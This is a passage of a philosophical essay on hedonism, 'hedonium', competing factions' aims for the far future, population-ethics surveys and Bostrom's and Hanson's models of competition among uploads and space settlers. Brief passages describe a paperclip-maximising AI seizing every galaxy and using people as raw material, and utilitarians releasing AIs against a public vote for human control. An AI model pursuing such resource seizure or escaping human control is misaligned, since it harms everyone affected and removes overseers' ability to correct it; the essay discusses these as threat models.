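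Some people also refused for reasons that Nozick had told them to ignore, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Weijers put about a third of the students' refusals in this group. Without them, there would still be 44 refusals to 13 acceptances, or 77% against the machine. Philosophers make such mistakes too. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

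So status quo bias seems to explain some of the refusals, but the experiments don't show that it explains most of them. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) notes that hedonists have used these results to deny that intuitions against their view are widespread. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) offers risk aversion as another explanation, and cites users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning and fulfilment there. Their experience shows that virtual lives can be worthwhile, but these users know they are in a virtual world and spend their time with other real people.

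Rowland's result is hard to explain if people care only about pleasure. More than 90% chose reality when it offered no extra happiness, and seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that he offered no option to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants explained their answers, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A better objection is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case reality matters too.

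Together, the experiments fit what Rowland calls "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism", the view that contact with reality is good for us but enough extra pleasure can outweigh it. This could favour hedonium, whose makers hope to offer far more pleasure than any machine in these experiments. But the happiness machines lack more than Boris gives up. He still feels that he has friends, makes decisions and strives for his goals, and he even grieves. None of the questions in the table was about whether he should exchange all that for one repeated moment.

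The pill is closer to Pearce's gradients of bliss. It changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so their feelings fit events less closely but they remain in the same world as their friends. This may be why the pill was more popular than the machine. Nozick's final objection to a life of constant happiness is that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". A composer who feels wonderful could have that, but a cube that runs a single moment of bliss has no life for its happiness to respond to.

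### Lopsided lives

Objective list theorists have trouble with the opposite case, a life that has nearly everything except pleasure. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) challenges *pluralists*, who hold that at least two kinds of thing are good for us in themselves. Imagine a scholar who has deep knowledge and loyal friends but is in severe pain and never feels any pleasure. It seems her life can be only so good, no matter how much knowledge and friendship she gains. Hedonism already implies this limit, but pluralists have to add it to their theory.

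Suppose a life with no pleasure and at least 50 units of pain can never score above 100 for well-being. Two scholars feel no pleasure, and each has a million units of knowledge and friendship. One has 50 units of pain and the other has 49.999, a difference neither could notice. The first scores at most 100, while the second might score nearly a million. Pummer calls such a large change from such a small difference *hypersensitivity*.

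The pluralist might answer that the threshold is vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one with hair. This does not help on the theory of vagueness that Pummer considers the default, because some pair of nearly identical lives still has very different scores, even though it is indeterminate which pair.

Another option is to limit how much goods other than pleasure can add to any life. In Pummer's example, where the limit is 1,000, going from 5 to 200 units of these goods raises a life's score by 699 points, but going from 500 to 20 million raises it by less than 0.01. Pummer finds it implausible that such a huge difference could matter so little. Still, this result seems easier to accept than hypersensitivity, since people often think that each extra unit of a good thing adds less than the one before.

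A pluralist could instead deny that the case is possible, because someone in constant agony could not concentrate on friends or books. Pummer replies that we can imagine a mind full of pleasure at every moment, then swap the pleasure for pain and leave the rest unchanged. This is hard to believe of a human but may be easier to believe of a designed mind, since adding a constant to an artificial agent's rewards need not change its behaviour. If pleasure and pain can also be changed without affecting behaviour, a civilisation could contain brilliant and generous scholars who are always in agony. A pluralist who sets no limit on the value of knowledge would have to say that enough of it could make even these scholars' lives wonderful.

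Happiness machines have the opposite imbalance, with plenty of pleasure and little else. A pluralist who says that no amount of bliss can make such a life very good needs another limit, and has to explain how much autonomy would remove it. Multiplying the goods together does not avoid the problem, because although a life with no autonomy scores zero, enough pleasure can raise the score of a life with a trace of autonomy as high as one likes. The pluralist can prevent this by capping how much pleasure can add to the score, but must then accept again that very large differences in pleasure can hardly matter.

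Pummer concedes that similar arguments might support other simple theories, such as the view that only satisfied desires are good for us. He still expects hedonism to do best, because almost everyone agrees that pleasure is good and pain bad, but people agree less about other goods. He says Eden Lin's reply to him, unpublished at the time, is a good one, but he believes he can answer it.

Hedonists face a version of the same problem. Many people think that a life of very mild pleasure, however long, could never be better than 1,000 years of ecstasy. A hedonist who agrees must accept either a sharp threshold of intensity or a limit on how much value extra time can add. Pummer thinks a hedonist can reasonably reject the claim instead, and accept that enough mild pleasure would be better. This matters for hedonium because the most efficient kind might consist of a vast number of mild pleasures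 rather than anything like Dostoevsky's ecstasy.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Someone who is unsure whether hedonism or an objective list theory is true could divide the energy between hedonium and rich lives. The table shows how four futures score on each theory, with the best outcome set at 100. The scores assume that hedonium is 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary minds, that rich lives with gradients of bliss are ten times as pleasant as ordinary ones, and that hedonium has no value on the objective list theory. On both theories, each additional unit of energy put to a given use adds as much value as the last.

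| Future | Score on hedonism | Score on the objective list |
|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 100 | 0 |
| All rich lives with ordinary feelings | 0.1 | 80 |
| All rich lives with gradients of bliss | 1 | 100 |
| Half hedonium, half rich lives with gradients of bliss | 50.5 | 50 |

If she thinks the two theories equally likely, the all-hedonium future has an average score of 50 and the mixed one 50.25. Mixing therefore adds almost nothing to the average, but it protects her from getting close to zero on the theory that turns out to be true. It also gives up about half of what was possible on both theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it achieves at least 50% of the value of the best feasible one, so the mixed future barely qualifies. If another theory with its own ideal use of energy were added, a three-way split would leave each theory with about a third.

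Rich, blissful lives are a better compromise if hedonium is less efficient than the table assumes. If hedonium were 100 times as efficient as ordinary minds, these lives would score 10 on hedonism and 100 on the objective list, for an average of 55. If it were only ten times as efficient, they would be as good as hedonium by a hedonist's standards, so there would be no trade-off. The case for hedonium in an uncertain world therefore depends heavily on whether removing a mind's memory, friends and projects saves as much energy as hedonium's supporters expect.

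Mixing also works better if one theory's goals take few resources to meet. Suppose an objective list theorist would be nearly satisfied with a single galaxy of flourishing people, because more of the same would add little. Bostrom's proposal to preserve the Milky Way and convert everything else to hedonium would then score close to 100 on both theories. It would score very low for an objective list theorist who counts every galaxy equally.

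Giving each theory's best outcome a score of 100 is itself controversial. When comparing bounded and unbounded views, Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider using a common unit based on something that has the same value under both theories. Here, that might be an ordinary person's pleasure. If the hedonist values hedonium at 1,000 of these units per unit of energy, and the objective list theorist values a rich life at 20, the choice matters far more under hedonism. Someone who thought hedonism only 10% likely would then favour hedonium by 100 to about 18. Other common units could give different answers, and neither theory determines which one to use.

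Hedonists and objective list theorists agree that agony is bad, so someone unsure which view is right should prevent it before deciding how to create the most good. She should also avoid converting matter that could later be used to produce what either theory values, because waiting would lose little when galaxies last for billions of years. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first people able to choose might lock in values they have hardly examined. Waiting helps only if those who control the matter in the meantime are willing to change their minds.

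## What would different factions do with this power?

The table describes ten factions that might use the power to edit minds and rearrange matter for very different ends. Each has supporters today or has been written about as a worry, and real groups would probably mix several of these aims. The last column matters because a faction whose value is linear in resources would compete for every galaxy, while one that needs only a planet can leave the rest to others.

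| Faction | Pleasure | Suffering | Appetite for resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarians | As much as possible, probably as hedonium | Remove it, unless some of it buys more pleasure | Linear |
| Suffering-focused groups | Anything from valuable to worthless | Prevent it first | Depends on how much suffering others would cause |
| Abolitionists | Graded bliss for all sentient life | End it completely | Enough to reach every creature that suffers |
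| People who want recognisably human lives | Happiness within a free life | Remove the worst, keep some grief | Soon satisfied, or linear if they want as many lives as possible |
| Supporters of a "worthy successor" | For the successor to decide | For the successor to decide | Depends on the successor |
| Religious and bioconservative groups | Mostly as nature gives it | Treat illness, accept some hardship | Soon satisfied |
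| Self-interested people | Their own | Remove their own | Soon satisfied, unless they want endless copies |
| Expansionists | Whatever helps growth | Whatever helps growth | Linear |
| Cruel or vengeful actors | Their own | Inflict it on chosen victims | Usually small, sometimes without limit |
| AI systems with unrelated aims | A by-product | A by-product | Often linear |

### Classical utilitarians

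A classical utilitarian would put all available energy to whichever use produced the most pleasure minus pain. If that use was hedonium, she would have no reason to stop at one galaxy. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, an excerpt from an essay by Pearce, describes how she might launch a utilitronium shockwave. Self-replicating probes would convert our galaxy, then its neighbours, then the local supercluster. The accelerating expansion of the universe would probably put galaxies beyond that out of reach. The technology may be centuries away, but she can't ignore the project, because her theory counts future pleasure as much as pleasure today.

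A classical utilitarian would get rid of suffering because it reduces the total balance of pleasure over suffering, but she would accept some if it led to enough extra pleasure. For example, if a century of miserable labour let her reach one more galaxy, the pleasure of the hedonium there could soon outweigh the labourers' suffering.

Pearce observes that this prospect appeals to almost no one, and he suspects that people fear losing themselves. A woman whose set point rises from 0 to +30 keeps her memories and most of her preferences. If her atoms became hedonium, the bliss would not seem to be hers. Pearce doubts that this reaction matters much, because people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or makes them forget who they are. But ecstasy ends and their sense of self returns, so their lack of complaint is weak evidence about bliss that never ends. He thinks hedonium can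 motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity. If so, a faction devoted to hedonium might start out very small.

### Suffering-focused groups

A group that gives pain twenty times the weight of pleasure can still support filling an empty galaxy with hedonium, as long as faults in the hardware produce less than one unit of pain for every twenty of pleasure. It would devote more resources than a classical utilitarian to preventing those faults, and it would be slower to launch probes that it could not recall.

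Strict negative utilitarians see no value in the bliss itself. Vinding (2022), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, explains that people may regard the absence of sentience as bad, neutral or the best state possible. When he was a classical utilitarian, he considered an empty galaxy tragic because it could have held happy minds. Someone who considers it the best state possible has a reason to keep settlers out, because a settled galaxy could be worse than an empty one but never better.

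Moderate groups would concentrate on safeguards against suffering risks, or *s-risks*, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A moderate group might, for example, ban dolorium or inspect digital workers for signs of distress.

How much territory a group wants in order to prevent suffering depends on what its neighbours plan to do. A strict negative utilitarian needs none if her neighbours are harmless, but if one of them plans to run miserable workers in a million galaxies, she will want to control all those galaxies, even if she then leaves them empty.

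### Pearce and the abolitionists

Abolitionists want to end suffering and keep minds that think and act. Pearce, an abolitionist and negative utilitarian, writes in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) that preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure, and that maximising happiness has no comparable moral urgency. Vinding, who edited the book, calls everything beyond the abolition of suffering "frosting on the cake".

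Pearce campaigns for superhuman bliss even though he is a negative utilitarian. One reason is that a negative utilitarian who takes even mild disappointment seriously will want life to be so good that nobody wishes it were better. Pearce also stresses that people need not be utilitarians of any kind to want bliss, so the goal may attract supporters.

Pearce rejects uniform bliss, at least for now, because wireheads have no wish to raise wirehead children and a pleasure that never varies carries no information about the world. On The Philosophy Forum, he imagines minds whose hedonic tone runs from +70 to +100. He chose a range wider than today's −10 to +10 to answer critics who expect a blissful civilisation to be less varied than ours, and he says it is not a prediction. He also allows that later generations might leave all warnings to unconscious machines and stay at +100 for ever. Their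 civilisation would then differ from hedonium mainly in running whole, complex minds rather than only the parts needed for pleasure.

Abolitionists could achieve most of this with few resources, because editing every creature on Earth would take a tiny share of the Sun's energy. Pearce can therefore accept the compromise in which hedonium fills the universe outside a protected bubble. He finds the politics harder than the engineering. He fantasises about a hundred-year plan, sponsored by the World Health Organization, to defeat the biology of suffering, but says this is "almost certainly" utopian dreaming.

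### Do classical utilitarians threaten life more than negative utilitarians?

People usually regard negative utilitarians as the more dangerous of the two, because extinction would end all suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would require a ruler to destroy humanity if he had a weapon that could do it instantly and painlessly.

Pearce argues that classical utilitarians pose a greater long-term risk than negative utilitarians. Once the biology of suffering is gone, a negative utilitarian has no further duties and can leave a happy civilisation alone. A classical utilitarian must still maximise pleasure, and the matter in happy people and animals could produce more of it as hedonium, so she seems obliged to convert them too.

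A classical utilitarian may have only a weak motive to take everything. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers guest essay that attacks utilitarians in the AI industry, describes a compromise from Shulman and Bostrom's paper on digital minds, in which humans keep 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. She would lose at most 0.01% of the possible pleasure by agreeing. If trying to take everything has a 50% chance of success, she should agree even if promising humans their share raises her chance only to 50.01%. But if she could safely take the last 0.01% as well, under her theory she should.

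Gambles are a greater danger. Suppose a hedonistic utilitarian can guarantee a civilisation of ordinary minds, or risk it for the chance to use the same energy for hedonium that produces 1,000 times as much pleasure. On her theory, the gamble is worth taking if it has more than a 0.1% chance of success, even if failure kills everyone. The essay in AI Frontiers raises a similar concern with an example in which the public votes to keep humans in control of AI, but utilitarians release AIs that share their values because they believe human control would prevent too much future well-being.

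In theory, a negative utilitarian would use this power no better. Pearce answers Smart's kind of objection by pointing out that human extinction would leave wild animals suffering with nobody able to help them. That is a good reason not to kill only humans, but it doesn't apply if someone can painlessly destroy all life on Earth. Abolishing suffering while preserving life might take centuries, during which billions of creatures would suffer, and destruction would prevent that suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would have to prefer destruction unless she expected our descendants to prevent even more suffering elsewhere.

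Pearce does expect something like that, since he says only our successors could take responsibility for the whole observable universe. But this undermines his claim that the duty ends. If suffering might exist around other stars, or someone might reinvent it, a negative utilitarian has to search and keep watch for as long as the danger lasts. She might police a happy civilisation very strictly to reduce a small risk.

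His claim therefore holds for a civilisation in which suffering has ended and cannot return. At that point, a classical utilitarian still has a reason to disturb people, but a negative utilitarian does not. Until then, the classical utilitarian has far more reason than the negative utilitarian to keep civilisation going, because extinction would prevent anyone from making hedonium later.

Pearce also argues that misery threatens survival. He says a miserable person might release a lethal pathogen, whereas constitutionally happy people couldn't conceive of doing so. Making people happy might reduce the risk from despair, but it wouldn't stop someone who launches a shockwave on principle, since that person could already be happy.

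The arguments above concern strict versions of both theories. Most people who lean towards either theory also accept rules against killing, and many are unsure that their theory is right. The essay in AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It shows that their theory could recommend a terrible gamble, which is weaker evidence of what they would do than an endorsement would be.

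### Human values for ever, or a worthy successor?

Most people would probably prefer a more familiar life to hedonium, with friends, work, children, and the freedom to make mistakes. A faction with this aim would see a pleasure machine as a poor substitute for a person. It could welcome better moods and an end to torture and depression, yet still want people to grieve when someone dies.

Such a faction may or may not need much space. Someone content with Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, which fits in one solar system, can leave the other galaxies alone. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* addresses people who want to maximise the number of happy lives. For them, as for makers of hedonium, value grows in proportion to the resources used. The two groups would compete for every star, because each wants to fill it with something the other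 considers a waste.

Supporters of human life also disagree about how much it should change. Answering readers' questions in April 2026, Moorhouse contrasted two views. On what he calls the "humanity forever" view, great futures keep many of our present values, and a civilisation run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about even if it reflected deeply on ethics and did nothing offensive. On the other view, which he illustrates with the writer Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", a great future has to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps in its inhabitants as well as their values. Moorhouse expects both sides to want to prevent obvious catastrophes from advanced AI, but then to disagree profoundly about what should happen next.

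The first side risks preserving our mistakes. If people in 1700 had fixed their values permanently, they would have preserved slavery. The second side has to settle what makes a successor worthy before handing anything over, and its supporters disagree about this. The essay in AI Frontiers divides people who want AIs to replace humans into utilitarians, who care about the AIs' well-being, and accelerationists, who care about intelligence, complexity and the use of energy. A brilliant machine that felt nothing could fully satisfy an accelerationist, but a hedonist would see no value in its existence.

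The essay quotes Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, as saying that human extinction would be acceptable if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Whether they are depends largely on what "best" means. Anyone who hands control to a successor without settling that leaves pleasure and suffering to chance or to the successor's preferences.

### People who see worth in suffering

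Some religious thinkers argue that hardship makes people better. The philosopher John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that God made the world as a place of "soul-making", where people develop virtues they could not have in a paradise. A faction with this view might still treat cancer and depression but refuse to remove grief, guilt or the pain of failure.

A contributor to The Philosophy Forum gave Pearce a personal version of the argument. His mother died when he was 25, and he had also been through harsh psychological illness. He called both devastating, but said they turned him from self-centred hedonism towards something like empathy. He admitted that this might be a kind of Stockholm syndrome, in which he had been forced to love his suffering.

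Pearce replied that people cope with pain by finding a purpose in it, but this becomes catastrophic when it persuades them to preserve suffering for everyone else. Young children and farm animals can't learn anything noble from their pain. Hundreds of thousands of people a year fail to make sense of theirs and kill themselves. The reply is strong where victims have no choice and gain nothing, but weaker against an adult who wants to keep her own capacity for grief because she thinks love would be shallower without it.

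*Bioconservatives*, who oppose altering human nature by technology, would limit editing even where it increased happiness. Those who only want to live unedited themselves need little territory, but those who believe editing is wrong for everyone need the power to stop it everywhere, much as a negative utilitarian needs the power to stop suffering. They may also come to accept more editing over time. Pearce predicts that they will take treatments against ageing as eagerly as any futurist, and someone who accepts an extra five hundred years of life may find it harder to refuse a cure for the resulting boredom.

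### Self-interest and expansion

People who edit only themselves would raise their own hedonic tone, perhaps to +30, remove their own pain, and do as they liked with everyone else. Their neglect could make others suffer, for instance if they used miserable digital workers because happier ones cost slightly more.

Self-interested people would not need much energy. Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste* imply that a single star could run about 10^25 human minds. If eight billion people each wanted a million copies of themselves, that would be 8 × 10^15 minds, less than a billionth of what one star could support. They could therefore be very greedy by today's standards and still leave nearly everything to others. The exceptions would be people who always wanted another copy, or who wanted more than their rivals had.

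An expansionist faction would always want more. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of accelerationism who also writes as Beff Jezos, argues that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". According to the essay in AI Frontiers, such views amount to a call to surrender to natural selection. Shulman imagines a civilisation with a similar aim, which cares only about spreading.

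A faction that treats feelings only as tools would build probes that suffer if pain made them work faster, or joyful probes if those worked better. It might also build probes that feel nothing, to save energy. Its aims alone are therefore not enough to predict whether the future it wanted would be pleasant or horrible.

### Cruel actors and indifferent machines

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann warned in 2020 about people in power with malevolent traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others for personal gain). They suggested that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had such traits, and worried that future technology could let a similar ruler keep power indefinitely. Such a ruler could set hedonic tone as easily as a benevolent one could.

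Even a sadist might have little use for dolorium. He probably wants victims who know him, plead with him and remember what they have lost, and dolorium can do none of this. Suppose he keeps ordinary minds at a welfare of −10, while everyone else lives at +1 on the same energy per mind. He would need about 9% of all energy to cancel out everyone else's welfare. If dolorium is 1,000 times as potent as ordinary minds, using 0.1% to run it would be enough. A sadist is therefore likely to cause much less suffering per unit of energy than someone who makes dolorium, perhaps to carry out a threat.

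A vengeful movement with strong moral convictions could be harder to satisfy, and more dangerous, than a sadist who only wants entertainment. A man who hates one enemy could torment a thousand copies of him and then tire of it, but a movement that believes its enemies deserve endless punishment may see each further copy as further justice, and would want unlimited energy to make more.

An AI system might be indifferent to anyone's feelings. The usual example is an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible. It would use people and hedonium alike as raw material because both contain useful atoms, and it would try to take every galaxy for the same reason. It might run vast numbers of programs to plan its factories, and if any of them could suffer, it would have no reason to shut them down. Some might also feel pleasure by accident.

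### How common are these aims?

Surveys give a rough idea of what people want now, though none of those below asked whether to fill galaxies with hedonium. The largest is a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it. The poll accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and asked "What should a future civilization strive for?" and "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" Respondents could also choose among 12 scenarios for the coming millennia. Anyone could take part, so the poll mostly reached people who were already curious about AI. Its size doesn't correct for that, so the respondents' top goal could be unpopular with the public.

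In more recent polling, reported in October 2025, the institute found that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. This suggests that many people are wary of handing the future to machines quickly, but we can't infer from it whether they would want graded bliss if someone offered it safely.

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that roughly one in ten people who build AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs would be morally better than us. He estimates that another one in twenty would accept it because AIs would be fitter to survive. The essay in AI Frontiers quotes these figures to support its case against utilitarians, but they are one person's guesses and are not based on a sample of the profession.

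Psychologists have measured more carefully how people weigh happiness against suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. The first used 474 Americans recruited online. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as when falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as when being tortured. They then said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. Other participants answered the same question about the share of each person's life spent happy.

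The average answers were 76% for people and 75% for time, or roughly three parts happiness to one part suffering. The galaxy with four units of hedonium to one of dolorium would narrowly meet that standard. Women asked for more happiness than men (78% versus 72%), and liberals asked for more than conservatives.

Torture may simply be more intense than love, in which case a classical utilitarian could give the same answer. The second experiment, with 356 participants, tried to address this with a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. A state of −1 or +1 was barely different from neutral. Each participant read that the happy people were either mildly or extremely happy, and the unhappy people either mildly or extremely unhappy. The last two columns below are calculated by taking "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100.

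| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Classical utilitarian's break-even share | Implied weight on suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | Extremely | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Mildly | Mildly | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Mildly | Extremely | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Extremely | Mildly | 62% | 1% | 160 |

If participants had multiplied intensity by a fixed moral weight, the last column would show the same number in every row, but it runs from 0.05 to 160. In the third row, an 82% share gives an average of 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 100, or about −17 per person. A classical utilitarian would call that world dreadful, yet the average participant would accept it, despite supposedly caring more about suffering than a classical utilitarian does. Participants seem to have counted how many people were happy or suffering and adjusted only slightly for intensity.

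Caviola and colleagues interpret their results as placing most people somewhere between classical and strict negative utilitarianism, which fits the first two rows of the table. Bruers, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, argues that it draws this conclusion too quickly because the question's wording may bias the answers. Someone asked when a world is "overall positive" may add a comfortable margin, so he suggests also asking the reverse question. If the same person said that a world needs 75% unhappy people to be overall negative, her first answer would reflect caution about borderline cases rather than extra concern for suffering.

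In the same paper, participants on average thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which suggests that few of them are strict negative utilitarians. They also slightly favoured creating a person whose happiness was neutral, and preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness. A reader commenting on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, found such views inconsistent and wondered what philosophers should learn from them. When the experimenters prompted participants to reflect, they preferred greater total happiness more strongly, so at least some first answers were not settled opinions.

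People's answers change far more when they are asked to act. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All refused. The least pleasure anyone would accept was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to other people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. The sample is tiny, but the gap between three to one and 800 to one suggests that many people who judge a world worthwhile would still refuse to cause the suffering in it.

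A survey by the economist Dean Spears suggests that most people do not hold extreme suffering-focused views. He described a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the chance of a life full of happiness and the chance of a life full of suffering were both relevant, while only 15% thought that suffering alone mattered.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that ordinary people's opinions support the Center's own priorities. Whether they do depends partly on how much good and bad people expect the future to contain. David Althaus, in *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause prioritization*, separates this expectation from how much someone cares about bad things relative to good ones. A person who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness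 but expects 1,000 times as much happiness as suffering would still prioritise survival, whereas she would prioritise preventing suffering if she expected equal amounts.

Althaus also suspects that there are many possible futures that 99.5% of humanity would find extremely bad, but perhaps hardly any that 99.5% would find extremely good. People disagree about the value of blissful computer programs, for example, so we can infer little about support for hedonium from a question about falling in love.

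### Would edited people give the same answers?

Even one person's answers can vary widely. Althaus gives the example of Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. He expects people's answers to shift over years or even weeks. People may also choose numbers arbitrarily, ignore how long an experience lasts, or fail to imagine a feeling they don't currently have. Vinding moved away from classical utilitarianism, which shows that someone can change sides without any editing.

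Editing would make these problems much worse. Today's respondents may undervalue +40 because they have never felt it. A person who had lived her whole life between +20 and +40 would have to judge torture without ever having had a headache. She might dismiss suffering as a historical curiosity, or find it so appalling that she would give up any amount of bliss to prevent it.

One result from Caviola and colleagues suggests that mood may matter less than this. Participants who said they were happier, at that moment or in general, did not ask for a higher or lower share of happiness. However, they all had human brains with an ordinary range of feeling, and most had presumably known real pain, so their answers can't show what happens after someone removes the lower half of that range.

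Pearce expects editing to change opinions, including his own. He says he finds life as evolution made it so bleak that he would rather nobody had been born into it, and he hopes that control of our reward circuitry will make "the nihilistic sentiments of NU antinatalists like me unthinkable". NU stands for negative utilitarian, and an *antinatalist* believes that it is wrong to bring people into existence. If his plan worked, future people might reject his view because life no longer gave them any reason to hold it, or because they could no longer understand it, which would not be evidence that it was false.

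A designer could also choose people's opinions directly. An engineer who wants approval for a galaxy of hedonium could build minds that approve of it, and one supporter who copied herself a billion times would outvote most of a continent. If a poll found 99% support among edited people, it could mean that they had tried hedonium and judged it well, or equally that their makers wanted that answer.

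## Would competition leave anyone free to choose?

A faction can act on its aims only while it controls some energy. If factions compete for the same stars, those that put everything into growth may end up with nearly all of them, while those that divert energy to enjoyment may end up with none. Natural selection would then determine how much pleasure and suffering future minds feel, as it did for animals, whatever most people would have preferred.

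### Minds that work and copy

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen. Both begin with *uploads*, digital copies of human brains that can duplicate themselves at will.

In one scenario, uploads find that buying a mental skill costs less than keeping it. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy may end up consisting of unconscious modules that trade with one another. Bostrom says this society would in a sense be uninhabited, because nobody would be there to benefit from its great wealth. In the other scenario, workers stay conscious but give up music, jokes and love for "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", perhaps for a tiny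 increase in some measure of output.

People today can afford such pleasures partly because human desires have not adapted to modern circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Children also take years to grow up. An upload's copy would be an adult immediately, so Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days. No economy could grow that fast for long, even if it spread through space at the speed of light. Incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay their running costs, and those that spent money on leisure would leave fewer copies.

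A small difference in copying rates is enough for one group to far outnumber another. Suppose uploads that only work leave 1% more copies per generation than uploads that also play. If the two groups start out equal in number, after 1,000 generations those that only work will outnumber the others by about 21,000 to 1 (1.01^1,000). At one generation a day, that takes less than three years.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Uploads need not attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by displays such as humour. Some displays also have no value in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed for status by destroying their own wealth.

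A mind that edits itself into constant bliss would disappear even faster than one that plays. *The Great Filter*, an essay on why we see no aliens, notes that colonists who linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". Pearce's gradients of bliss need not have this problem, because selection acts on what a mind does. The composer at +20 to +40 is at no disadvantage if she works as hard as an ordinary composer and uses no more energy. Her bliss might still put her at a disadvantage when work is dangerous, because she has more to lose by dying than her less happy rivals do.

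### Why Bostrom wants a single authority

If selection works against enjoyment, Bostrom sees only two remedies. A civilisation could prevent minds that live only to multiply from appearing, or it could change the conditions of competition so that minds that enjoy life do well.

Prevention alone would fail. Engineers could almost eliminate copying errors, but an upload might still turn into a joyless worker through learning, an upgrade, or a new combination of modules. Stopping that would mean banning nearly all experimentation. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure if it helped them to multiply, and there is no decent way to remove them. Bostrom therefore prefers to change the conditions of competition, for instance by taxing outsourcing and using the money to subsidise minds that keep their own faculties.

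He does not expect a free market to do this by itself. More productive minds might steal from the others or capture the government. Minds that enjoy life might change their values over time, or have offspring with different ones. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her contribution will make almost no difference, so she spends her money on something else.

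A single country could not solve the problem either, since its taxes would make it less productive than its neighbours. It might even abandon the taxes early if it foresaw defeat. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. To govern settlers around distant stars, a singleton could give them all a basic desire to obey its laws, and put off settling space until it knew how to do that reliably.

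Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is likely, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He also describes how minds that enjoy life could survive without a planned singleton. In a war between agents who can commit permanently to an alliance, each side would have reason to recruit minds that enjoy life, so some of these minds would end up on the winning side with guaranteed safety. But the winning alliance would be a singleton, and the war might kill everyone first.

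### Burning the cosmic commons

Even a singleton would lose control if settlers escaped its reach. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models how such settlers would spread. He treats space as a desert with oases such as stars. A *seed*, a craft that can build copies of itself, lands at an oasis, turns the matter there into an economy, and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first to arrive takes it. After many generations, the settlers at the frontier are the descendants of those who moved outwards fastest, whatever else their ancestors wanted.

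Hanson's central equation counts how many new colonies each colony founds at the very front, where every oasis is still free:

*G = N ÷ A*

Here *N* is the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, so 1,000 survive and *G* is 1,000. The colony could have left sooner with fewer seeds, or flown faster and lost more of them, and still had descendants. Any colony that does so pulls ahead of the rest. This continues until *G* falls to 1, when a colony's entire output founds just one successor. Settlers then cannot spend anything on pleasure without falling behind.

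Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, compares the settlers' lives to those of wild animals and people living at subsistence level, though he thinks the settlers could still find happiness. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

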